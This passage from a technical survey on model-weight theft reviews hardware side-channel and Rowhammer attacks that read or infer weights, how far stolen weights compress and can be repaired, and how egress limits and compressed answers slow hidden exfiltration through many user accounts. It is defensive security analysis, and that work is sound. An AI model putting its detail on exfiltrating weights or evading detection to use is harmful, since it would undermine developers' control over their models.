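For example, an attacker can send a row of dark pixels with one bright pixel and move the bright pixel inwards from the edge. If the filter is three pixels wide and the layer pads the row to keep its output the same length, the bright pixel affects two outputs at the edge and three further in. If the filter is five pixels wide, the bright pixel affects three outputs at the edge, then four, then five. The attacker can work out the filter's width from the point at which moving the pixel stops changing the traffic. This works even when pruning has removed most of the filter's weights, as long as some filter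 in the layer still has a weight in its outermost column.

The second clue is how long the chip takes to compress each layer's outputs as it writes them. Because the chip has to go through the zeros as well as the values it keeps, this time reflects the output's uncompressed size, which the volume of traffic no longer shows. Using both clues, Yang and colleagues narrowed the possibilities to fewer than 100 candidate architectures, few enough for an attacker to train and compare.

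HuffDuff does not recover the values of the weights that remain after pruning. In *NeuroPlug*'s comparison of four well-known attacks on memory and caches, only the one by Hua and colleagues recovers parameters as well as architecture.

### Reading a whole model in transit

The attacks above work around encryption or other barriers that hide the data from the attacker. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) exploited a connection with no such barrier. In many computers, the GPU is a separate card that receives the model and its instructions from the main processor over a connection called PCIe. This traffic was unencrypted, so a device plugged in between the two could record the weights themselves.

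The attacker is a customer who has paid to run a model on their own premises, inside a machine the developer has locked down. The developer may have encrypted the disk and protected the main processor's memory, but the customer can open the case. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture and needs no training data.

The recording is hard to interpret. Running the model on a single picture generates millions of packets, many out of order, and only 1% to 2% are useful. Nvidia does not document the format of the commands. Zhu and colleagues first ran their own networks to build a database that matches pieces of GPU code to the types of layer they perform. They then used it to identify the target's layers and pick out its weights and settings.

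The Hermes attack recovered the complete architecture and all the weights of three image classifiers, on three different graphics cards, in 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test pictures per model, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. No attack based on queries, power or access patterns comes close to this, but those attacks infer the weights, while Hermes reads them directly. The attacker also has to record at the right time, because a server that loads a model once and keeps it in the GPU's memory sends the weights across the connection only during loading.

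Encrypting the connection removes this leak, but *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recovered weights from encrypted memory by studying changes in the ciphertext.

### Inferring weight bits from memory faults

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Opening one row repeatedly and rapidly makes charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows and can flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. A program without special privileges can cause this by reading its own memory in the right pattern, and may change data that belongs to another program.

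*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used Rowhammer to read data rather than change it. Whether a vulnerable cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in the rows beside it. An attacker running a program on the same machine as the victim can try to place a vulnerable row of their own next to a row of the victim's weights. They then hammer the memory and check which of their own bits have flipped, learning something about the neighbouring bits without permission to read them.

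The method recovers only some of the bits, but a few can considerably narrow the range of values a weight could have. An 8-bit weight can be any whole number from −128 to 127. In the usual format, the first bit gives the sign, so if it is 0, the weight lies between 0 and 127. If the second bit is 1, the weight lies between 64 and 127. Rakin and colleagues trained a substitute network while keeping its weights close to the values that the leaked bits allowed.

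The substitutes reached more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That accuracy alone is little evidence that the theft helped, because anyone with the full public training set can match it without stealing anything. The leaked bits are valuable to an attacker who has much less data than the developer had. The substitutes are also approximate copies, unlike the one from Hermes, because training fills in everything the faults did not reveal.

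### Memory faults on GPUs

For a decade, researchers aimed Rowhammer attacks at the memory of ordinary processors, which is separate from GPU memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attacks to the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. It flipped bits in a model's weights, which made the model less accurate, but it did not read any weights, so it damaged the model without stealing it. Several stronger attacks followed within about a year, and most of those aim to control the machine.

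Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) read model weights from a GPU's memory in *GPUBreach*. A GPU keeps a page table for each program, which translates the program's addresses into physical locations in memory. They flipped one bit in an entry of their own program's table, so that the entry pointed to another part of the table. The program could then rewrite its own translations and read or change anything in the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

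The researchers found 34 bits they could flip on their A6000, nine of them in useful positions. Finding each useful bit took about three hours, and the attack itself then took 17 seconds on average. They used it to steal cryptographic keys and to reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to zero by altering a single instruction. They also showed that it could leak a language model's weights.

Weights are in one respect an easier target than keys, because a model that is serving customers stays in GPU memory much longer. Copying the entire memory takes more than ten seconds, but the keys stayed there for less than a millisecond, so Lin and colleagues had to predict where they would appear. An attacker who copied the weights would also get the exact stored numbers, with no calculation or measurement error.

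One A6000 holds 48 gigabytes, so a 3.6-terabyte model would fill 75 of them, and an attacker would have to repeat the process on each card. But models of that size run on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on such GPUs. The attacker also has to run their own code on the victim's GPU. GPUBreach is therefore a more realistic threat to a small model on a shared workstation or a cheap cloud card.

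Lin and colleagues assumed that error correction was switched off, as it was by default on the cards of two cloud providers they checked. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the memory can repair one wrong bit and detect two. It can slow a GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Nvidia recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, show that it is not enough. Earlier attacks spent as much time on decoy rows, which distract the memory's built-in protection, as on the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that matter and causes far more flips. The comparison below uses the A6000 throughout and includes two further attacks from 2026, GeForge and GDDRHammer:

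| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Lower accuracy in a damaged model |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the whole system |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the whole system; theft of keys and language-model weights |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the whole system |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and extra privileges despite error correction |

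With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes, which is more than the error correction can repair. Across four types of GPU with error correction switched off, GPUThor found 387 double flips and two triple flips. Error correction can miss a triple flip. A double flip makes the GPU shut down, but only after about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. With error correction switched on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour.

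GPUThor demonstrates crashes and privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights it was never given, but it does not demonstrate model theft. However, control of the page table allowed GPUBreach to read weights, so it would be unwise to assume that error correction prevents such theft.

News reports do not always separate these results. The Hacker News (2026) lists stolen keys, reduced accuracy and control of the main processor among GPUBreach's consequences, but not the leaked weights. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the researchers on the weights. It also explains that GPUBreach, unlike GeForge and GDDRHammer, takes over the main processor even when the computer restricts which parts of main memory the GPU can reach.

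### Traffic between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) investigated what one user can learn about another from a shared link. Heavy traffic from the victim slows the attacker's transfers. Nvidia's performance counters, which help programmers tune their software, also report the total traffic on a link, including other users' traffic.

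Zhang and colleagues used these clues to identify which of 18 scientific and machine-learning programs a victim was running, with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of about 98%. They also identified which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was drawing with the graphics program Blender, with an F1 score of about 92%. On Google's cloud, the Blender attack still scored more than 88% when attacker and victim had separate virtual machines and separate GPUs. Nvidia has released a driver update that can block access to the counters, but cloud customers can often install an older driver.

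These results reveal which program someone is running and something about the data it is processing, but not model weights. An attacker could at most use such a fingerprint to infer which of several known neural networks is running. Zhang and colleagues tested two older generations of NVLink and left the newer one, and the switches that connect GPUs in larger systems, to future work.

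## How far can stolen weights be compressed?

A thief who has to send the 1.8-trillion-weight, 3.6-terabyte model from the first section over a low-bandwidth connection will want to compress it first. How small the file can get depends on how much damage to the model the thief will accept, and how much of that damage they can repair later.

### Lossless compression

Lossless compression makes a file smaller without changing any of its numbers. One classic technique, Huffman coding, gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. Suppose half the symbols in a file are A, a quarter are B, and an eighth each are C and D. Codes of equal length take two bits per symbol, while the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 average 1.75 bits.

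Cloudflare, which runs AI models in data centres worldwide, applied this technique to weights in 2026. As Galicer, Nikulin and Branch explain in *Unweight*, the usual 16-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The sign and fraction bits look random, so they barely compress. The exponent has 256 possible values, but 16 of them cover more than 99% of the weights in a typical layer, and an exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information. An ideal code would need 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, about a third less than 16.

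Cloudflare compressed the feed-forward layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by about 30% and left the other layers uncompressed. This shrank the whole model by 15% to 22%, with the larger saving in the version meant for sending between sites. With a 22% saving, the 3.6-terabyte file would still be 2.8 terabytes. Other systems reportedly save about 30%, which would leave 2.5 terabytes. Better lossless codes can't shrink the file much further because half the bits in each weight look random.

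### Rounding weights for everyday use

To compress the weights further, a thief has to discard information. Developers already do this with quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7 multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 is stored as 3 and unpacks as 0.3. The software must also store the scales, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight if every 64 weights share one 16-bit scale.

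Four-bit models perform almost as well as the originals, according to *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025), but preserving performance at three, two or one bits is much harder. This is partly because a few influential weights can widen the range the allowed values must cover, which leaves larger gaps between the values available to ordinary weights.

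A thief can accept more damage from compression than a company can, because the stolen file doesn't have to run until it has been unpacked and repaired. A company that retrains a quantized model must keep each weight at one of the values the quantized format allows, whereas a thief can convert the weights to ordinary 16-bit numbers and retrain them without that restriction.

### Vector quantization with a codebook

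Vector quantization rounds several weights together. It replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list, the codebook, and stores only the entry's position in the list. Take eight weights in four pairs, and a codebook with the entries (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5):

| Original pair | Nearest entry | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.5) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| (−0.5, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) |
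| (1.1, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (−0.7, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.5) | (−0.1, −0.1) |

One bit identifies the entry for each pair, so each weight takes half a bit. A second codebook, with the entries (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), can encode the remaining errors using another half a bit per weight. This restores the weights exactly in this example, but with real weights each extra stage only reduces the error.

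The k-means algorithm finds the entries by assigning every group to its nearest entry, moving each entry to the average of its groups, and repeating. The thief also has to send the codebook, but it adds few bits per weight when the matrix is large. A codebook of 256 entries, each holding eight 16-bit weights, takes up 32,768 bits. For a matrix of 16.8 million weights, that adds 0.002 bits per weight to the one bit per weight for the positions.

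### Compress first, repair later

Brown and colleagues built their attack on this technique. They split each layer's weights into groups, applied k-means, and encoded the remaining errors in one to four further rounds. They also gave each group a scaling factor. They chose the group sizes and other settings to minimise the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed weights. After unpacking the model, they repaired it by training it on public web text and then on example instructions and answers.

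They tested two open models from Alibaba. The repair budget was 1 billion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B but only 50 million for the larger Qwen2-7B. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and the loss on C4, a collection of web text, where lower means better prediction. They compared the results with AQLM, a leading quantization method for models that have to run efficiently:

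| Model | Bits per weight | Ratio | MMLU, repaired copy | MMLU, AQLM | C4 loss, repaired copy | C4 loss, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1x | 56.5 | – | 3.28 | – |
| | 2.03 | 7.9x | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 | 3.65 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9x | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 | 6.39 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6x | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1x | 70.5 | – | 2.55 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5.3x | 65.5 | 65.6 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
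| | 2.26 | 7.1x | 61.2 | 60.3 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7x | 48.5 | 34.0 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

Most of the knowledge in the repaired copies must have come from the compressed weights rather than the repair training. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to networks with random weights, those networks scored 25.6% and 27.4%, about the same as guessing.

The comparison with AQLM is harder to interpret. At 0.58 bits, AQLM's loss on the smaller model is 8.49, worse than the 6.07 that random weights reached after retraining, which suggests that the AQLM models did not receive comparable retraining. Much of the gap at low bit counts may therefore come from retraining rather than better compression. The gap still matters for security because a thief can retrain, but it does not show that this codebook method is the best one to use before retraining. On the 7B model, the two methods barely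 differ at 2.26 bits and above.

### Do the results support 16x or 100x?

Brown and colleagues claim 16x compression of Qwen2-1.5B without a loss in performance on tasks, but the result behind this claim, at 1.15 bits, is 13.9x. At that ratio, the 3.6-terabyte model would compress to 259 gigabytes rather than 225. The accuracy loss of 1.6 points is small, but the C4 loss rises considerably, from 3.28 to 3.69. This increases the perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) from 27 to 40.

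The original table's labels are reversed, with the most compressed models in the rows marked "low compression", so readers can easily misjudge the method. At 0.58 bits per weight, the smaller model loses eight points on MMLU and its perplexity reaches 72. Brown and colleagues' estimates of how long a theft would take assume 32x compression, or half a bit per weight, which is slightly more compression than they tried on either Qwen2 model.

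Brown and Mazeika claimed "up to" 16x compression in an earlier abstract of this work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* The 2026 paper gives 16x to 100x "with minimal trade-offs", and suggests that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160x. These higher figures are based on the mean squared error of the weights. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run the compressed Llama-3-70B on any tasks.

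A low mean squared error in the weights is weak evidence that a compressed model still works, because the error depends on how large the original weights were. Replacing every weight with zero gives an error of 0.0004 if a typical weight is 0.02, but only 0.0001 if a typical weight is 0.01. Larger networks tend to have smaller weights, so their errors can look small even when most of the information in the weights has been lost.

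Information theory gives another reason for doubt. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, no method using *R* bits per weight could bring the mean squared error below 2^(−2*R*) of the weights' variance. The limit is 25% at one bit and 87% at 0.1 bits, while storing only the average gives 100%. Real weights have some structure, so a method can beat this limit, but perhaps not by much. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 40% to 50% of the weights' overall size at about one bit, which is 16% to 25% after squaring. The almost flat error curve for Llama-3-70B may therefore reflect the size of its weights more than how well they survive compression.

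The tests on Pythia, a family of small open models, are inconclusive. Brown and colleagues write that the loss starts to worsen sharply at around 0.1 bits, but the caption for the smallest model's results gives 0.5 to 0.6 bits.

### Compression near and below one bit

Other researchers have been trying to compress large models to the same sizes so that they can run on cheap hardware. Their results offer an independent check, but the advertised bit counts may leave out some of the data that has to be stored. Chen, Ye and Jiang (2025), in *HBLLM*, report an average of 1.08 bits per weight. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, count scales, grouping information and other extras, and get 3.25 bits for one variant of HBLLM and between 2.5 and 3.5 for three other "1-bit" methods.

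Published bit counts also tend to leave out parts of the model. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) follows an earlier paper in excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers and the last layer, which scores tokens. If those parts hold 2% of the weights and stay at 16 bits while the rest shrink to 0.1, the average is 0.02 × 16 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.42 bits per weight, a compression ratio of 38x instead of 160x. *LittleBit*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, reports a memory saving of only about 31x at a nominal 0.1 bits per weight. A thief could compress the remaining parts too, but that might damage the model.

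A format that stores a separate sign for every weight cannot go below one bit per weight. Several recent methods avoid this limit by replacing a matrix with the product of two thinner ones that contain only +1 and −1, along with some scales. *NANOQUANT* (Chong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a format in which a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns takes (*r* + 16)(*m* + *n*) bits, where *r* is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a width of 2,032 gives exactly one bit per weight, and a width of 1,008 gives half a bit. Chong, Kim and colleagues used this format to shrink Llama-2-70B from 138 to 5.35 gigabytes, a ratio of 25.8x.

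Codebooks can also compress weights to less than one bit each. In *BTC-LLM*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) first reduce the weights to signs, then replace runs of signs with positions in a codebook of common patterns. With a codebook of 256 ten-sign patterns, for example, an 8-bit position replaces ten signs, which comes to 0.8 bits per weight. They report an accuracy drop of only 3.1% for LLaMA-2-13B at 0.8 bits per weight.

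Zhao and colleagues' method, AF1, also uses thin sign matrices, but its results at one bit are less encouraging for a thief. LLaMA-3-70B, which Brown and colleagues suggest might survive at a tenth of the size, fell from 79.1% to 61.8% on seven fairly easy tasks where a wrecked model scores about 25%. The losses were larger on harder tasks. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, whose file shrank about 10x from 29.5 to 2.9 gigabytes, dropped from 94.8% to 64.7% on school mathematics problems and from 89.6% to 49.8% on programming. Brown and colleagues tested neither mathematics nor programming, so the small drop they found on MMLU may understate the damage.

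However, AF1's final step adjusts only the scales and leaves the signs fixed, using 128 short passages, or about 262,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues used almost 4,000 times as much text on their smaller model and let every weight change. A thief could unpack an AF1 model and do the same, so these scores are not the best a thief could achieve. None of these experiments combines a large model, fewer than one bit per weight, a billion tokens of repair and tests on hard tasks, and checking the most alarming claims would require all four.

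*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a firm lower limit of 1.58 bits per weight, the information needed to choose between three values such as −1, 0 and 1. This limit concerns which functions a network can represent while its weights stay quantized. It does not directly apply to a stolen copy that the thief unpacks to 16-bit weights and retrains.

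### Do larger models compress better?

If they do, results on small models understate the risk to the most valuable ones. *QuIP* (2023) found early support for this, since the gap between 2-bit and 4-bit versions shrank as models grew beyond 2 billion weights. Mei and colleagues' newer measurements cover five sizes of Qwen3. Set beside the uncompressed perplexities that Chong and colleagues report, they show a weaker trend:

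| Weights | 16 bits | About 1 bit | Increase | About 0.55 bits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12.66 | 22.96 | 81% | 38.80 | 206% |
| 1.7 billion | 9.39 | 16.72 | 78% | 25.63 | 173% |
| 4 billion | 7.89 | 13.80 | 75% | 24.24 | 207% |
| 8 billion | 7.00 | 11.82 | 69% | 18.21 | 160% |
| 14 billion | 6.37 | 10.91 | 71% | – | – |

At one bit, the damage shrinks only a little as the model becomes 23 times larger, and at 0.55 bits it follows no steady pattern. Each figure comes from a single run. Mei and colleagues also calibrated their method on text from the same collection they used for testing, which probably overstates how well all the compressed models perform.

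The advantage of size is clearer when the loss is measured in accuracy. With AF1 at one bit, Qwen3 lost 14.3 points at 8 billion weights, 12.9 at 14 billion and 8.2 at 32 billion. LLaMA-3 lost 27.0 points at 8 billion and 17.3 at 70 billion. Size is not the only factor, since LLaMA-3 at 70 billion weights lost more than Qwen3 at 8 billion.

The length of training may be another factor. AF1 roughly doubled the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, from 5.47 to 11.20, but more than tripled that of LLaMA-3-8B, from 6.14 to 22.18. Meta trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text as Llama 2. A model that stores more knowledge in each weight may tolerate less error. If so, heavily trained commercial models could be harder to compress than their size suggests. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two models also differ in other ways.

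*OneBit* (2024) found that the actual compression ratio rises with model size, presumably because the parts left uncompressed make up a smaller share of the file.

Brown and colleagues' own task results suggest the opposite. Qwen2-7B at 1.5 bits per weight scores 48.5% on MMLU, while Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits scores 54.9% with a file about a sixth of the size. The larger model still predicts web text better, with a loss of 3.22 against 3.69. It also received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and repair. Larger models plausibly suffer less relative damage up to 70 billion weights, but a model with 1.8 trillion would be about 26 times that size.

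### The cost of compressing and repairing a copy

Repairing a compressed model takes far less computing than training the original. Alibaba trained Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens, so the billion tokens used to repair the smaller model are about one part in 7,000. If the same fraction were enough for a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, repair would cost about $14,000. Larger or more heavily compressed models might need a higher fraction. The 50 million tokens used on Qwen2-7B, one part in 140,000, were too few to undo the damage at 1.5 bits. A hundred times the smaller model's fraction would still be only 1.4% of the original training.

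The thief also needs suitable training text. Public web pages and instruction data may restore general language ability but not skills that the developer taught with private data. The thief could fill some of these gaps by buying answers through the original model's public interface and training the stolen copy on them, which would combine theft with distillation.

The thief has to compress the weights before sending them, probably on the victim's machines, and this takes computing power. Chong and colleagues took 13 hours to compress Llama-2-70B on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. At the same rate per weight, a 1.8-trillion-weight model would take about 330 GPU-hours. Their method also requires running the model on sample text to find which errors matter most. Brown and colleagues use k-means, which needs only the weights, but they acknowledge that the defender might notice the extra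 computation. They suggest that an attacker could keep it low by compressing and sending the weights in small pieces.

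## How much does a limit on outgoing data slow a theft?

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or data centre in a given time, so it sets the minimum time a thief needs to send the compressed weights. If a connection carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, sending the 259-gigabyte file from the previous section takes more than two and a half days, even if the intruder controls every computer behind the connection.

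Model weights are far larger than most secrets, while the text that customers receive is small, so a cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights without blocking that text. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Such a cap would not protect a list of passwords, which fits in a fraction of a second's traffic.

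Greenblatt imagines a future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes after compression, and which writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. At two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 terabytes, 16 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt assumes that software could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, which would reduce the books to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The size comparison therefore depends heavily on how well text compresses.

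Greenblatt also gives an economic reason to expect a limit on a model's output relative to its size. A developer who spends a training budget efficiently uses about 20 tokens of text per weight. If the model would write far more than that, the developer would do better to spend more on training, so he doubts that output will exceed the training text by more than a factor of ten or a hundred. That bound is loose, because its upper end is 2,000 tokens per weight. It also applies best to a company's largest model, because companies train smaller ones to write a lot of text cheaply.

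A limit on outgoing data doesn't have to leave room for prompts, which come from outside, or for rejected drafts and hidden reasoning, which can stay in the data centre. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. An intruder could still misuse the model inside the data centre without copying it.

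### How long would a hidden theft take?

Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days with a simple formula:

T = M / (R × E × N × s)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *R* is the compression ratio. *E* is the data that each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the theft takes *T* days and the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing it on any day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

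The model in this example has 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. A typical user reads ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts and hides data in a tenth of the output, so the thief can send 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, about 0.6 gigabytes. At that rate, sending the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, the thief has about a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 32x shortens the theft to 188 days and raises that chance to 83%.

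The results change enormously if users also receive pictures, sound or video:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Success | Compressed 32x | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | 99.98% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 99.98% | 7 minutes | over 99.99% |

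Brown and colleagues' main claim is that compression shortens a theft from months to days. This matches the table row with one image. For a service that sends only text, compression shortens the theft from 16 years to six months.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The thief's need to hide accounts for more of the 6,000 days than the cap does. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief controls 0.2% of 100 million daily users and uses a tenth of the text those accounts receive, which is one part in 5,000 of all outgoing text. All the users together receive 3 terabytes a day, so a thief who took over the whole connection could send the uncompressed model in 1.2 days. A real company would divide this traffic among several data centres, each of which could have a lower cap.

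Every quantity in the formula changes the time proportionally, so the most important ones are those that could plausibly vary most. The most important is the type of output. Sending one image a day shortens the theft by a factor of 51, which is more than 32x compression does, and sending half an hour of video a day shortens it by a factor of more than 38,000.

The figure of 200,000 accounts is also doubtful. It is about eight times the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counted in the distillation campaigns against Claude. With 24,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take more than four years and succeed 21% of the time. But a thief could use each account more heavily than an average user does. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) informally estimates that a group of about 20 AI safety researchers, using coding agents and other tools, receives 5 gigabytes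 a week. That is about 1,200 times as much per person as Brown and colleagues assume. If the estimate is right, 170 such accounts could receive as much data as 200,000 ordinary ones.

A compression ratio of 32x may also be too optimistic, because Brown and colleagues' small model had already lost a lot of accuracy at 28x. At 13.9x, where the model lost far less, the text-only theft would take 432 days and succeed 65% of the time. Compression therefore makes a large difference even at this lower ratio.

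Brown and colleagues have little basis for their detection rate of 0.1% a day, which they call highly situational. At 1% a day, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time, but the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 96% of the time because the defender would have so few days to notice it.

With a constant detection rate, the thief can also add accounts at no extra risk. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out any link between activity and detection. Suppose instead that each account has a small chance of exposing the theft each day. The compressed text-only theft takes 37.5 million account-days, whether the thief uses 200,000 accounts for 188 days or 100,000 for 375. The total risk would be the same either way, so adding accounts would make the theft faster but no safer. Compression would still make it safer because it reduces the number of account-days.

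### Keeping pictures and video away from the weights

Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model and the image generator on separate servers and limiting the traffic between them, so that the language model doesn't share the image generator's fast connection. The language model could send the image server a 100-word description of the picture, about 4,800 bits, and the image server could send the finished 12-million-bit image to the customer. By the formula, this would lengthen the one-image theft from 118 days back to almost 5,900, or from 3.7 days to 184 with 32x compression.

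The image system has its own weights, which would remain behind the faster connection. Separation also helps less when the model itself produces pictures or speech, because its server has to send out more than a short description.

### Compressing answers to lower the cap

The defender can't set a cap below the traffic that customers need. In a round-number example from *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a company sends out a terabyte of text a day and its model takes up a terabyte, so the cap can't guarantee that a theft takes longer than a day. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and the daily text from each data centre, which gives a similar ratio.

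Compressing the answers allows a lower cap without turning customers away. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre runs the valuable model and an outer one deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for tokens the model rated as more likely. A token given a 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, one at 50% takes 1 bit, and one at 0.1% takes 10 bits. The outer data centre repeats the predictions to turn the bits back into text.

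Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this on text from real chatbot conversations, using Mistral-7B to make the predictions. This compressed the text 5.6x. Small adapters trained on particular topics raised the ratio to 11x, or 10x when a program had to choose the adapter from the customer's question alone. At 10x, a token still takes about 1.5 bits, 15 times as many as Greenblatt hoped for. His 8 billion books would then fill 150 terabytes, one and a half times the size of the weights.

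Customers seldom need one exact wording, so a company can also save data by changing the answer. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, which raised the compression ratio from 14x to 26x. The rewritten text was about a quarter as long but harder to predict, so the ratio only nearly doubled. Choosing the most compressible of several solutions changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The researchers did not test whether the answers remained clear or useful for learning.

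One extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. Haiku, a small Claude model, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus, a larger model, answers them, and Haiku revises the draft. The questions use no outgoing data because the server that runs Opus can run an identical copy of Haiku to work out what it would ask. On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of them.

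These results are far from a working product. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Opus was given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen with a real customer. Haiku also corrected almost as many mistakes when it answered its own questions. It fixed 19% of its mistakes on school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered, and 6.5% compared with 7.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore came from letting Haiku check its work, and the ten bits from Opus added little.

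*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates the minimum time a theft would take with each method. The comparison uses a 1-terabyte model and a company that sends 1 terabyte of text a day before compression. For the adapter, it uses a size of 100 megabytes and 1 gigabyte of text a day.

| How the company sends its answers | Approximate saving | Time to steal the model | Time to steal the adapter |
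|---|---|---|---|
| Without compression | 1x | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Arithmetic coding with a general model | 5x | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Arithmetic coding tuned to the topic | 10x | 10 days | 1 day |
| Brief rewrites (mathematics and code) | 20x | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 250x | 250 days | 25 days |

The thief can compress the weights too. If the terabyte contains a trillion 8-bit weights, reducing them to 1.15 bits each leaves 144 gigabytes, which shortens the ten days in the third row to about a day and a half. Arithmetic coding also requires the two copies of the weaker model to make identical predictions, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that small rounding differences between machines can prevent this.

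The times in the table assume that the intruder takes over the entire connection. A commenter objected that a company would notice if every customer's request failed for a day. The post's author agreed, but values the worst-case figure because it holds even when monitoring fails. The limit is also easy to check, since the limiter could be fewer than 200 lines of code or the capacity of a cable. Greenblatt also suggests putting several independent meters on the outgoing line. The limit has to cover all the servers together, or a thief who controlled 10,000 of them could take a ten-thousandth of the model from each. It also needs some room for busy hours, though a limiter can allow short bursts while keeping the daily total fixed.

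A lower cap does much less against the patient thief in Brown and colleagues' scenario, who uses one part in 5,000 of the traffic and would stay under almost any limit customers could tolerate. Stopping that thief depends on detecting the accounts or the hidden data. The cap mainly prevents a theft from finishing before anyone can respond.

### Small adapters gain little

An egress limit protects weights because they are large, so it offers little protection for a private LoRA adapter on a public base model. The group of 20 researchers receives about 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could send out an adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes in 20 minutes to 7 hours. Even limiting answers to ten bits, if that worked every time, would delay the theft of a 100-megabyte adapter by only 25 days.

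A thief also needs few resources to hide the theft. At Brown and colleagues' rate of 24,000 hidden bits per account per day, a thief with 100 ordinary text accounts would need 87 days to send the uncompressed 26-megabyte adapter described at the start.

### Anthropic's egress controls

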